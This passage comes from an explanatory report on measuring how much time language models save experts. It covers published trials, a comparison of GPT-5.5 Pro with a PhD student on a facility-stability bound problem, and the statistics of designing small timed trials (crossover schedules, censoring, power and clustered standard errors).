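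In the other two experiments, quality depended on people's impressions. Ju and Aral had 1,168 other people rate the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Advertisements made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than those made with a human partner. A single quality score would have hidden this difference between text and images. When they ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two kinds performed about equally well overall.

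At Procter & Gamble, the model seems to have provided some of the knowledge that a specialist from another department would have had. Commercial staff working alone without it tended to propose commercial ideas and research staff technical ones, but when they used it, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. A biologist might otherwise go to a statistician for this kind of help, so this finding is more relevant to scientific work than the product ideas themselves are.

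However, the 22 people who scored those proposals were business or engineering students or recent graduates, and their scores agreed only weakly (correlation about 0.2). Averaging over hundreds of proposals can still reveal a difference between groups, but not whether a product would work. In a scientific trial that relied on such scores, an analysis that is persuasive but wrong could score well.

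Both experiments also found that people working with a model produced more similar work. This matters little to someone who needs one good advertisement, but if five members of a laboratory each ask the same model for a hypothesis, they may test fewer different ideas than if each had asked a different colleague. Measuring the time each person saves would not capture this loss of variety.

### A model in place of a PhD student

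Fish's comparison is the only one of the four about new scientific results, and the only one with a model from 2026. The problem comes from mathematical economics. Suppose a town can open any of g facilities, such as a pool or a library, and every resident uses the open facility they like best. A choice of facilities is *stable* if each open one has at least t users and no closed one has u or more residents who would prefer it to every open one. Stability is easier to achieve when u is higher or t is lower.

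The researchers wanted to know when a stable choice must exist, whatever the residents prefer. The answer depends mainly on the ratio

r = (u − 1)/(t − 1)

Mathematicians narrow down the critical value of r by raising its lower bound or reducing its upper bound until the two meet. A *lower bound* is a value below which they have found preferences that allow no stable choice. An *upper bound* is a value at or above which they have proved that a stable choice always exists.

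When the two senior researchers, Gonczarowski and Hart, stopped work on the problem in 2020, they had a five-page manuscript with a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of g − 1. They conjectured that the true answer was 2. Fish then joined them, and the three disproved the conjecture by raising the lower bound to 23/11, or about 2.09, for seven or more facilities. They also reduced the upper bound to g − 2.

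In May 2026, Fish gave the old manuscript to GPT-5.5 Pro and told it to improve either the upper or the lower bound. The model reached an upper bound of g − 2 in all three attempts, which took 27 to 34 minutes each. It never got past 2 in three attempts at the lower bound, which took 58 to 80 minutes each. Fish suspected that the manuscript's false conjecture had misled the model, because no better lower bound could exist if the conjecture were true. So she ran three more attempts with a warning that the conjecture was probably false. Two made no progress, and the third produced a proof that appears to be wrong.

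The model did much better when it started from the published paper, which includes the results the three had reached together.

| | Lower bound (higher is better) | Upper bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers' manuscript, 2020 | 2 | g − 1 |
| Published paper, with the student | 2.09 | g − 2 |
| Model, starting from the manuscript | 2 | g − 2 |
| Model, starting from the published paper (best single attempt) | 2.5 | g/2 + log₂(g + 1) |

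Starting from the paper, the model beat the lower bound of 2.09 for nine or more facilities in all ten attempts. Its constructions had a cyclic structure similar to the paper's. When a second model repeatedly prompted it to keep going, it raised the bound to about 2.67 in just over six hours. For the upper bound, eight of ten attempts brought only trivial improvements. The best attempt gave the formula in the table, which is lower than g − 2 when there are at least 12 facilities.

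On the lower bound, GPT-5.5 Pro failed six times to take the step that the three researchers had taken, but could easily go further once they had taken it. In this one case, the student and the model look more like complements than substitutes. Fish considers the student's advantage fragile because the model had already thought of searching for constructions by computer but hadn't searched far enough.

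#### Why this is not a measure of hours saved

The study reports the model's running time to the second, but not how many hours the student worked, how long the senior researchers spent with her, or how long it took to write the instructions and check the model's proofs.

A comparison of hours could favor either the student or the model, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the senior researchers spent 40 hours working with the student and ended up with both new bounds. With the model, they would have spent five hours checking its upper bound and then had to find the better lower bound themselves. If that had taken 60 hours, the student would have saved them 25 hours compared with the model, even though she worked far more slowly. If it had taken 10 hours, the model would have saved them 25 hours instead.

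The student's results came from three people working together, while the model worked alone from a single instruction, so the comparison also varied more than the helper. Fish acknowledges that back-and-forth collaboration with the model would be more realistic but says it is hard to test. On the other hand, the comparison covers only the two general bounds. The published paper also settled the problem completely for five and six facilities, which the manuscript had not done, but the comparison does not count this for or against the model.

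The choice of problem also favoured the student, because Fish picked one on which she and her co-authors had succeeded and published. Some student projects produce nothing, and a fair sample would include them. The model could have had an advantage too, since it had web access while the finished paper was online. Fish found no sign in its outputs or the summaries of its reasoning that it had looked the paper up, and the manuscript's different terminology would have made the link hard to spot. The comparison used one problem, one student and a handful of attempts, and a different choice of any of them could have changed the result.

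The study contains one measured time difference, between the model's attempts with and without a person's hints. When Fish added hints about promising directions, attempts at the published paper's lower bound finished 18 minutes sooner on average, but the results were no better. For the upper bound, the hints saved no time, but both non-trivial improvements came from attempts with hints. Time an expert spends on a good instruction can therefore improve the results without making the model faster.

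### Experts' ratings of a model's help

AI developers often release a new model with a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and the tests they ran before release. For biology and chemistry, these tests can include sessions in which specialists work with the model and then rate how much it helped them. These ratings cost much less than a timed trial, and an experienced scientist may notice useful suggestions that time measurements would miss.

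A rating doesn't measure how much time the expert saved. Suppose a scale runs from 0 for no help to 4 for transforming the work, with 2 meaning "saves meaningful time" and 3 meaning "as useful as consulting a specialist". A biologist who chooses 2 might have saved one hour of a ten-hour task, or eight. One who chooses 3 hasn't consulted a specialist about the same task, so she is comparing the model with a colleague she remembers or imagines. Another biologist may have a much better colleague in mind and choose 2 after an equally useful session. An average of 2.5 across a dozen experts therefore can't be converted into time saved compared with working alone or with a specialist.

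People's impressions can also differ from measured results. In discussion groups held months after the reproducibility experiment, people from AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although Brodeur and colleagues had measured no speedup. At Procter & Gamble, people with the model produced better proposals on average, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposals to rank in the top tenth.

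A developer that already has specialists available could learn more from a small crossover trial, in which each specialist does one harmless task with the model and a comparable one with a qualified colleague. The ratings would still be worth collecting, because the developer could check whether specialists who rated the model as highly as a colleague also finished as quickly with it.

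## How should a timed trial with experts be designed and analysed?

Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a language model saves its biologists more time than a colleague would. It recruits twelve biologists who regularly analyse data on gene activity, and prepares three data sets, A, B and C. In each, the task is to find which genes respond to a certain drug. Each biologist analyses one data set alone, one with a colleague and one with the model. Twelve people are too few for a precise answer, but enough to show how such a trial works.

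### Before the first task

For each task, the institute first fixes the data, the question and what the biologist has to hand in. It does this before anyone knows which tasks will allow the model, because people may otherwise pick or reshape tasks to suit it. Becker and colleagues had their developers describe each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Even then, the scope of a loosely worded task can grow. The developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

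The institute also sets the *quality threshold*, the standard that work must meet for its completion time to count. Here, the list must include at least 18 of the 20 genes that a panel has agreed on and no more than two others, and the code must run on a clean computer. The institute sets this threshold before seeing the results because it might otherwise be tempted to accept a fast answer that fell just short.

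Next, it *registers* a plan by putting a dated copy in a public archive. The plan specifies the main measure of time, the main comparison, and how the analysis will treat unfinished or wrong work. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers can see what they changed and when. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers registered the protocol before the participants started and the analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They lowered one success threshold after the study had ended, but they did not yet know the groups, which makes the change less suspicious.

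The trial should use one exact model version throughout, named in the plan. Participants in one eight-week trial got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so its results reflect a changing mixture of models.

Everyone then practises with the model on a data set that isn't part of the trial. Too little practice makes the model look less useful than it would be in ordinary use. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, participants who would use the AI tool had five minutes to read an introduction to it. The biology novices all had four hours of training in using language models, even those who would later work without one. Training everyone before randomisation is fairer, because the groups then differ only in what they can use during the tasks. In the institute's trial, the biologists also need a practice session with their human partners.

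### What to randomise

Researchers can let chance decide which people work with the model, which tasks allow it, or in what order each person meets the conditions.

| Chance decides | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people get the model | *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* | Nothing learned with the model can affect the same person's work without it | Differences between people can hide the effect |
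| Which tasks allow the model | Becker and colleagues | Each expert serves as their own comparison | Experts may hold back or abandon tasks |
| Which condition each expert meets on each task, and in what order | Nadgir and colleagues | Differences between people and between tasks largely cancel out | Effects of one condition can carry over to the next |

Randomising people works best when the groups start out alike. The product design trial randomised designers and product managers separately, so each group had 25 of each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's expertise and their experience with AI beforehand, and balancing the groups on both.

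Randomising tasks rather than people requires fewer participants, but every expert must do some work without AI. METR (2026) found in its follow-up trial that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks for this reason. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Randomising people would reduce this problem, but it would discourage even more people from joining, since some would have to work without AI for the whole trial.

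A crossover design, in which every expert works under every condition, fails if each biologist analyses the same data set with and without the model, because they already know the answer on the second attempt. Randomising the order does not fix this. Suppose the analysis takes ten hours alone or six with the model, but a biologist who has already done it needs only two hours either way. If half of them are randomly assigned to start alone and the other half to start with the model, the average is six hours alone and four with the model, so the apparent saving is 33% instead of the true 40%.

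The institute therefore gives each biologist three different data sets and follows this schedule, with two randomly chosen biologists on each row:

| Biologists | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A alone | B with colleague | C with model |
| 3–4 | B with model | C alone | A with colleague |
| 5–6 | C with colleague | A with model | B alone |
| 7–8 | A alone | B with model | C with colleague |
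| 9–10 | B with colleague | C alone | A with model |
| 11–12 | C with model | A with colleague | B alone |

Every data set appears equally often under each condition, so an easy data set can't favour the model. Each condition also comes first, second and third equally often, so ordinary *learning effects*, such as biologists getting faster as they get used to the format, benefit all three conditions equally.

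A *carry-over effect* is harder to remove, because it comes from one particular condition. Suppose a biologist learns a shortcut from the model that cuts her next solo analysis from ten hours to seven. In the schedule, half of the solo analyses come after work with the model, so the solo average falls to 8.5 hours. If an analysis with the model takes six hours, the apparent saving drops from 40% to 29% because people used what they learned from the model in their solo work.

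Nadgir and colleagues randomised the order of tasks and had evaluators start each attempt on a fresh or fully reset machine, so no files or installed software carried over. Researchers can't reset people, but they can check for carry-over by comparing only the first task each person did. In the institute's trial, this leaves four biologists per condition, too few for a main result but enough to reveal a very large carry-over effect. To check for learning, Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight tasks that each developer did with AI allowed. The slowdown hardly changed, so the developers' early attempts with the tools probably didn't cause it.

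### Recording time when an agent is working

Studies measure time in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, lists methods including direct measurement, rating scales and interviews. It concludes that studies can usually be compared only on whether work became faster or slower, not by how much.

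Agents make this worse because the expert can do something else while they run. Suppose one of the biologists would need two hours to analyse a data set alone. With an agent, her morning looks like this:

| Time | What she does | Category | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | Writes instructions | Active | 15 |
| 9:15–9:45 | Watches the agent work | Waiting | 30 |
| 9:45–10:45 | Reviews a manuscript | Other work | 60 |
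| 10:45–11:10 | Checks the result and finds an error | Active | 25 |
| 11:10–11:20 | Explains the correction | Active | 10 |
| 11:20–11:50 | Answers email | Other work | 30 |
| 11:50–12:00 | Checks again and accepts | Active | 10 |

The expert was active for 60 minutes, a saving of 50%. Including waiting time, she spent 90 minutes and saved 25%. The analysis took 50% longer from start to finish than it would have without the agent.

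The institute has to choose its main measure in advance. Elapsed time is right if a colleague needs the result before starting an experiment. If the biologist's own hours are scarce, active time plus waiting is better, because she got nothing else done while she waited. Leaving out the other 90 minutes makes sense only if she reviewed the manuscript and answered the email as well as she normally would. The institute could test this by giving everyone the same side task, such as sorting abstracts, and comparing how much they finish under each condition.

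Time spent on checking and correction counts toward the task's total, even if it happens the next day. Screen recordings are more reliable than an agent's log, which can miss time spent reading. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds, separating writing code from prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and idling. In the usable recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up.

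The recordings were also used to check developers' self-reported times. For the same tasks, the estimated slowdown was 24% from the reported times and 25% from the recording lengths. This was in early 2025, when most model responses arrived quickly, so the agreement may not hold for agents that run for an hour.

Some experts run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes developers who start another AI session while they wait for the first one to finish, and who did nearly as much of their coding this way as with a single session. If a biologist starts agents on two data sets and finishes both after three hours of switching between them, there is no obvious way to divide the three hours between the tasks. Researchers can either forbid parallel work, which makes the trial less realistic, or time both tasks together. Timing them together requires randomising whole batches or days,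 so that the biologist never has one task with the model and one without it open at the same time.

### Keeping AI out of the other conditions

Participants who are supposed to work without a model can easily use one by accident. A search engine may put an AI-written summary above its results, and a code editor may complete a line with a language model. Becker and colleagues labelled 54 recordings of AI-free tasks and found somebody using AI in three of them, at least once apparently by mistake. Some of their developers used separate editors for tasks with and without AI, to avoid switching on an AI feature out of habit.

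Nadgir and colleagues told evaluators to add "-ai" to every Google search, which suppresses the AI summaries. In the novice biology trial, the researchers blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the group without models reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Experts who work at their own desks for several weeks are harder to supervise, so the institute may have to provide computers and record the screens.

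If experts use the model on a few of the tasks they were assigned to do alone, the trial will usually understate how much time the model saves. Suppose an analysis takes 10 hours alone and 6.7 with the model. If experts use the model on a tenth of the solo tasks without reporting it, the solo average falls to 9.67 hours and the apparent saving falls from 33% to 31%.

The main analysis should keep every task in its randomly assigned condition, even when the expert broke the rule. This approach is called *intention to treat*. People are most likely to break the rule when they are stuck, so excluding those tasks would remove some of the hardest solo tasks and make working alone look faster than it is. Tasks should also stay in their assigned condition when experts don't use a model they are allowed to use. Becker and colleagues found no AI use in 16.4% of the recordings where AI was allowed.

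### Grading without knowing the condition

A grader who knows that a model helped with an analysis may look harder for mistakes or be more impressed by it. In a *blind* assessment, the grader doesn't know which condition the work came from. The institute removes names, dates and chat logs, puts all the work in the same format, and shuffles the conditions together. In the novice trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the laboratory samples and mixed the groups together before testing.

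Blinding is harder with written work because graders may recognize a model's style. The institute can ask graders to guess the condition of each analysis, then report how often they guess correctly. If they are right 90% of the time, the grading was not really blind. A threshold based on a list of genes and on whether the code runs is less open to bias than a general score for quality.

Two people should grade at least some of the work independently, using the same criteria for every condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests requiring an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 means the graders agree perfectly. If agreement is much lower, the institute should clarify the criteria and test them on practice work before the trial begins.

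The easiest way to apply the threshold is to keep timing until the work passes. In the product design trial, moderators stopped the clock only after checking that the design matched the target. But the moderators also ran the sessions, so they could see who had the AI tool. The institute could instead have a second person grade the work in another room, with the clock paused during grading. The grader should say only whether the work passed, because detailed advice would make them another collaborator.

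### Turning times into a saving

The institute now has 36 times, three from each biologist. A simple average for each condition would be easy to explain, but it wouldn't use everything the schedule makes possible. A regression can separate the effect of the model from the speed of each biologist and the difficulty of each data set:

log T = expert effect + task effect + b_H·H + b_M·M + error

T is the time an analysis took, and log is the natural logarithm. H is 1 if the biologist worked with a human partner, and M is 1 if she worked with the model. Each is otherwise 0, so both are 0 when she worked alone. The error term covers everything else that affected the time, such as a bad night's sleep.

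To see what b_M means, compare the same biologist on the same data set with the model and alone. The expert and task effects cancel, and apart from the error

log T_M − log T₀ = b_M, so T_M / T₀ = exp(b_M)

So exp(b_M) is the time with the model divided by the time alone. In the same way, exp(b_H) is the time with a partner divided by the time alone. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the time with the model compared with the time with a human partner:

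T_M / T_P = exp(b_M − b_H)

Suppose the analysis gives b_M = −0.4. Then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so working with the model takes 33% less time than working alone, a speed-up of 1.49. A task that would take ten hours alone takes 6.7 hours with the model. If b_H = −0.25, the same task takes 7.8 hours with a colleague. The ratio of the time with the model to the time with the colleague is exp(−0.15), or about 0.86, so replacing the colleague with the model saves 14%.

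To compare the model with the colleague, the institute needs a separate confidence interval for b_M − b_H. The data may clearly show that the model beats working alone but leave it unclear whether the colleague does. That wouldn't prove that the model beats the colleague, because the colleague's effect may be just as large but measured less precisely.

If some biologists also worked with both a colleague and the model, the equation would need another term, b_HM·H·M. If b_HM is zero, the model changes the time taken by the same proportion with or without a colleague. A positive value means the colleague and the model are substitutes, and a negative value means they are complements.

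Published trials have used similar regressions with small variations. Nadgir and colleagues included effects for each evaluator and each paper, but estimated how much longer the work took without the agent. Their coefficient was 0.7485, and its exponential is the time ratio they report, 2.11. Reversing the sign gives b_M = −0.7485, or a time ratio of 0.47.

Estimating the task effect requires several people to do the same task. In Becker and colleagues' trial, each task was done only once, so they measured difficulty by the developer's own forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The developers made these forecasts before the coin flip, so its result couldn't influence them. Average times were 34% longer with AI allowed, but the regression that adjusted for the forecasts estimated a 19% slowdown, because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

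#### What logarithms hide

Analysing the logarithm of completion time compares times as proportions and stops a few very long tasks from dominating the result. This is a drawback if the model occasionally causes a very long delay, because the analysis gives that delay less weight.

Ten analyses might each take a biologist ten hours alone. With the model, nine might take five hours each and the tenth 50, because the biologist spends days tracking down a mistake. The regression would report a saving of about 37%, but the total time would fall by only 5%, from 100 hours to 95. The exponential of b_M equals the ratio of average times only if the regression's error terms are spread in the same way with and without the model, so the institute should report the total hours as well as the regression result.

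#### The effect of using the model

The coefficient b_M measures the effect of being assigned the model, even if some people don't use it. Suppose biologists use the model on 84% of the tasks where it is allowed and 6% of the tasks where it isn't, which is close to what Becker and colleagues saw. Assignment then changes whether they use it on 78% of tasks. Dividing a b_M of −0.4 by 0.78 gives −0.51, which corresponds to a time ratio of 0.60 and a saving of 40%.

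This larger figure applies to tasks where the assignment determined whether people used the model. It depends on the assumption that access makes no difference unless people use the model. It doesn't extend to tasks where experts chose to ignore the model, since they may have had good reason to expect no benefit.

### Attempts that never finish

Most trials stop unfinished attempts at a *time cap*. If the cap is four hours, the researchers know only that an unfinished attempt would have taken longer than four hours. Statisticians call such a time *censored*.

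Suppose five analyses would take experts working alone 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours, and the model would halve each time. With a four-hour cap, the experts would finish all five analyses with the model but only three alone.

| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Average alone | Average with model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, so everyone finishes | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 50% |
| Leave them out | 2.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 10% |
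| Count them as four hours | 2.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 36% |

Leaving out unfinished attempts makes the estimated time saving almost disappear, because it drops the slowest solo work but keeps the same tasks in the model condition. Counting each unfinished attempt as four hours is better, but it still records an analysis that would have taken seven hours as taking four.

The product design trial has the first problem, because its analysis of times included only completed tasks, and people with the AI tool were about 20 percentage points more likely to complete the hardest one. If the tool helped slower people to finish, their long times were counted only in the AI group, and the true saving was probably larger than reported. The study by Nadgir and colleagues has the second problem. Five of its 25 sessions without an agent reached the three-hour cap, and none of the sessions with an agent did.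 The analysis treated the capped sessions as if they had taken exactly three hours, so the reported figure of 2.11 is probably too low.

#### Survival methods

Medical researchers developed *survival methods* to study how long patients live. These methods can include unfinished attempts without assuming when they would have ended. The best known is the *Kaplan–Meier curve*, which shows the share of attempts still unfinished at each moment. Whenever someone finishes, the curve falls in proportion to that person's share of everyone still working, so if one of ten people finishes, it falls by a tenth of its current height.

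For example, five biologists start, and one finishes after an hour, so the unfinished share is 80%. Half an hour later, another has to leave because her child is ill. After two hours, one of the three who remain finishes, so the unfinished share falls by a third, to 53%. The biologist who left counts for as long as she was working, and this method doesn't require a guess about when she would have finished.

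This works only if people leave for reasons unrelated to how long they would have needed, such as a child's illness. If someone gives up because the problem is too hard, the institute should count her as still unfinished at the cap.

There are several ways to turn these curves into a time saving:

- *The median.* In the five-analysis example, half of the people have finished after 3 hours alone and 1.5 hours with the model, so the median gives the correct 50% saving despite the cap. It is unknown if fewer than half finish.
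- *The restricted mean.* This is the average time people spend unfinished before the cap, or the area under the curve. Here it is 2.8 hours alone and 1.8 with the model. The difference of one hour is correct as a statement about the first four hours, but not about how long the whole task takes.
- *A regression for censored times.* This keeps the equation for log T, but for an unfinished attempt it uses the probability that the time exceeds the cap. The ratio exp(b_M) keeps its meaning, although the result depends on an assumption about how long the longest tasks would have lasted.

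In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the restricted mean time to succeed at growing cells was about six days shorter with language models. This difference combines any gain in speed with a higher success rate (69% compared with 55%), so it doesn't mean that successful people finished six days sooner.

When survival methods don't fit the data, researchers can test how much the missing times matter. Becker and colleagues were missing about 12% of their times for work after code review. They first filled in each gap with the average for its condition. Then they assumed that every missing time was an hour with AI and zero without it, and then the reverse. The estimated slowdown with AI ranged from 14% to 23%, so even the extreme assumptions didn't reverse the result.

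### Work that is fast but wrong

Suppose a biologist hands in an analysis after two hours with the model, but her list of genes fails the threshold. If the institute can return it and she needs another two hours to correct it, her time is four hours. Developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had to make any changes a code reviewer requested, and their recorded times included this work. It took an average of 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

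When grading takes weeks and the institute can't return the work, it should count a wrong analysis as unfinished at the cap. Treating it like the analysis of the biologist who left early would assume that the scientist who submitted it was still on her way to a correct answer. But she had already stopped working, and her wrong answer would have stood if no one had graded it.

Excluding wrong analyses from the comparison is no better, because it can overstate the time saved. Suppose twelve analyses with the model take two hours each, but four are wrong, while twelve solo analyses take three hours each and are all correct. Among correct analyses, the model appears to save a third of the time. But a biologist doesn't know in advance which four are wrong, so all twelve need checking. If each check takes an hour, the model saves no time, even before anyone repairs the mistakes.

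Some tasks have no known correct answer. Nadgir and colleagues compared their results with the values printed in the papers being reproduced, but those papers could be wrong. Their times therefore measure how quickly people completed a reproduction attempt, not how quickly they reached a verified result. In such cases, researchers can ask independent experts to redo a random sample of the work.

A threshold also doesn't measure how far work exceeds it. Some developers in METR's study said the amount of testing and documentation they produced for a task changed when they could use AI. If a biologist spends the hour the model saved on a useful extra check, the trial records no time saving. The institute can detect this by having the blind graders score the quality of accepted work as well as decide whether it passes.

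## How much can a handful of experts show?

Trials with experts are usually small. Five people did all the work in Nadgir and colleagues' trial, and METR's developer trial had 16. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 experts for *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, which compared them with AI agents on protein design. All had a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience, but only seven had the hands-on experience with protein-design software that the researchers preferred. The researchers had the resources to give the experts only three of the benchmark's nine tasks, with time limits of one, four and two hours.

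Much scientific work takes far longer than that, and few specialists can give up a week for somebody else's experiment. Large trials are also hard to keep current. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that researchers can't rerun a trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit a new group of people. A careful study of long tasks can take months or years, and by then the model may be out of date.

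### How many experts a trial needs

The *power* of a trial is its probability of producing a statistically significant result if the model really has an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, in which a model with no effect would produce a significant result, in either direction, 5% of the time.

The other inputs here are invented for illustration. The true speed-up is 1.5, and the logarithms of completion times have a standard deviation of 0.8. This means that about two-thirds of people would need between 4.5 and 22 hours for a task that typically takes ten. The calculation has three steps:

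1. *Convert the speed-up to a logarithm.* The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405.
2. *Find the precision required.* An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.405/2.8 = 0.145.
3. *Solve for the number of experts.* If n experts in each arm do one task each, the standard error is 0.8 × √(2/n). Setting this equal to 0.145 gives n = 2 × 0.8² × 2.8²/0.405², or about 61.

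The trial needs about 122 experts in total. If the task takes ten hours alone, they will work for roughly 1,000 hours.

Pairing reduces this a lot. As in a crossover design, each expert does two comparable tasks, one with the model and one without, so much of the difference between people cancels out. If the two log times have a correlation of 0.6, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or about 0.72. The number of pairs needed is then (2.8 × 0.72/0.405)², or about 25, which means 25 experts and roughly 420 hours. If the tasks are poorly matched and the correlation is only 0.2, the trial needs 49 pairs.

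Comparing the model with a colleague is much harder, because the difference is likely to be smaller. In the earlier example, replacing the colleague with the model cut the time by 14%, a difference of 0.15 in log time. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting this difference would take about 180 pairs.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* against taking the expected effect from a small pilot study, because pilots that look interesting usually overestimate it. If the institute's pilot showed a speed-up of 2, the same formula would give a sample size of only nine pairs. If the true speed-up were 1.5, a study with nine pairs would have about 40% power.

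### Fifty tasks done by five people

Researchers learn less from 50 tasks done by five people than from 50 tasks done by 25 people. If one of the five is unusually good at directing an agent, all her tasks with the agent will be fast for the same reason. Timing her on more tasks doesn't show whether other scientists share her skill.

Let J be the number of experts and m the number of tasks each does under each condition. Let σ be the standard deviation of one expert's log times from task to task, and τ the standard deviation of the model's effect from expert to expert. Then

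(standard error)² = τ²/J + 2σ²/(J × m)

More tasks per expert shrink only the last term. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the results are:

| Experts | Tasks per expert | Total tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.14 |

Five experts need about 180 tasks to give an estimate as precise as 25 experts give with 50. With only five experts, the standard error of the estimate can't fall below 0.13, however many tasks they do.

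An ordinary regression treats the fifty tasks as independent and largely misses the variation between experts. A *clustered standard error* accounts for this variation by adding up each expert's deviations from the regression's predictions and measuring how much these totals differ between experts. If one expert's deviations are all positive or all negative, they produce a larger total because they don't cancel out.

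Pesaran and Xie (2026) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that this method works well with many experts but tends to give too small a standard error with few. If there are five experts, each supplies a fifth of the data and pulls the regression toward her own times, so her deviations from it look smaller than they should. One correction, the *jackknife*, compares each expert's times with predictions fitted to the other experts' data. Another, CR2, enlarges the deviations, which removes the bias exactly if the researchers assumed the right pattern of errors.

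Even a corrected standard error is only a rough estimate when it comes from five people, so the confidence interval has to extend more than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side. Nadgir and colleagues used the CR2 correction and widened their interval in this way. Their figures imply a multiplier of about 2.9, which puts the 95% interval for their time ratio of 2.11 at roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The usual multiplier would have given 1.8 to 2.5.

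When each person works under only one condition, the size of the bias depends mainly on the smaller group rather than the total number of people, so a trial with four experts using the model and 40 working without it is still small. In simulations with only two treated clusters, Pesaran and Xie found that adding untreated clusters made little difference. They also warn that when one group is very small, their own correction can produce a negative variance, which is impossible.

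A *hierarchical model* treats each expert's speed-up as one draw from a wider population of experts. It estimates the average and the spread, so it can help predict how much the next scientist will gain. It also pulls extreme individual results toward the average. For example, a biologist might have a measured speed-up of 4, based on five tasks under each condition, while the average is 1.5. With the values of σ and τ above, her own data get a weight of 0.47 and the average gets 0.53, so her estimated speed-up is 2.4.

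With five experts, though, the spread is very uncertain. Even if the researchers knew each person's speed-up perfectly, the true standard deviation could be anything from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. The answer then depends heavily on what they assumed about the spread beforehand, so they should report how it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### Why significant results tend to be too large

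A small trial can reach significance only if its estimate is large. The next table continues the paired example, with a true speed-up of 1.5. It uses the normal distribution, which makes the smallest trial look somewhat better than it is.

| Pairs | Power | Smallest significant speed-up | Average significant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81% | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 28% | 1.77 | 2.13 |

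With twelve pairs, an estimate must be at least 1.5 to be significant, so every significant result that favours the model overstates the true effect or, at best, matches it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Gelman and Carlin calculate that significant results overstate the effect by about 12% on average at 80% power, and that the problem becomes serious when power is below 50%.

A small sample weakens the comparison with a colleague most. If the model truly saves 14% of an expert's time compared with the colleague, a trial with twelve pairs has only an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Across many such trials, the significant results would show an average saving of about 40%, and about one in thirty would favour the colleague.

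*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls it a fallacy to assume that an effect must be strong if even a small trial could detect it, because noise can also push an estimate past the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring p < 0.005 for new causal claims, which would reduce false alarms. But stricter thresholds make the estimates that pass them even more exaggerated, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a study of brain-imaging research, points out. With that threshold, the average significant speed-up in the twelve-pair trial would rise from 1.77 to about 2.

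*Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) objects that one can call an observed effect exaggerated only by comparing it with a value known from other evidence. That is a fair point about any single trial, since a small trial may happen to be right. The bias comes from selective publication. If researchers published every twelve-pair trial, significant or not, the log estimates would average out to the true effect. In practice, *Principles and Guidelines* notes that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

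### Comparing fields or levels of experience

A trial large enough to measure an average speed-up is usually far too small to show who benefits most. If researchers split their experts into equal groups of juniors and seniors, the standard error of the difference between the groups is twice that of the average speed-up. If the true speed-up is 1.84 for juniors and 1.22 for seniors, a ratio of 1.5, detecting the gap would take about 100 pairs, compared with 25 for the average speed-up. A gap half as large on the log scale would take about 400.

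A common mistake is to compare juniors and seniors by testing each group separately. With twelve pairs in each group, a speed-up of 1.6 among juniors would be statistically significant, while one of 1.4 among seniors would not. But the ratio between the two speed-ups is only 1.14, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2, so the trial would provide hardly any evidence that juniors benefit more.

Nadgir and colleagues had papers from machine learning and the social sciences but said their sample was too small to investigate whether the agent helped more in some fields than in others. In a small sample, one person's score can create a difference between groups. In Cai and colleagues' data on generating protein variants, the seven experts with the preferred experience averaged 0.94, and the other four averaged 0.72, with a margin of 0.24. A single score near zero among the four would be enough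 to produce the whole gap.

Researchers who care about a particular subgroup should therefore name it in advance and recruit enough people to test it. They can still explore other differences, but should present any they find as ideas to test in the next trial. If they check ten subgroups in which no difference exists, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result.

### When the authors are the participants

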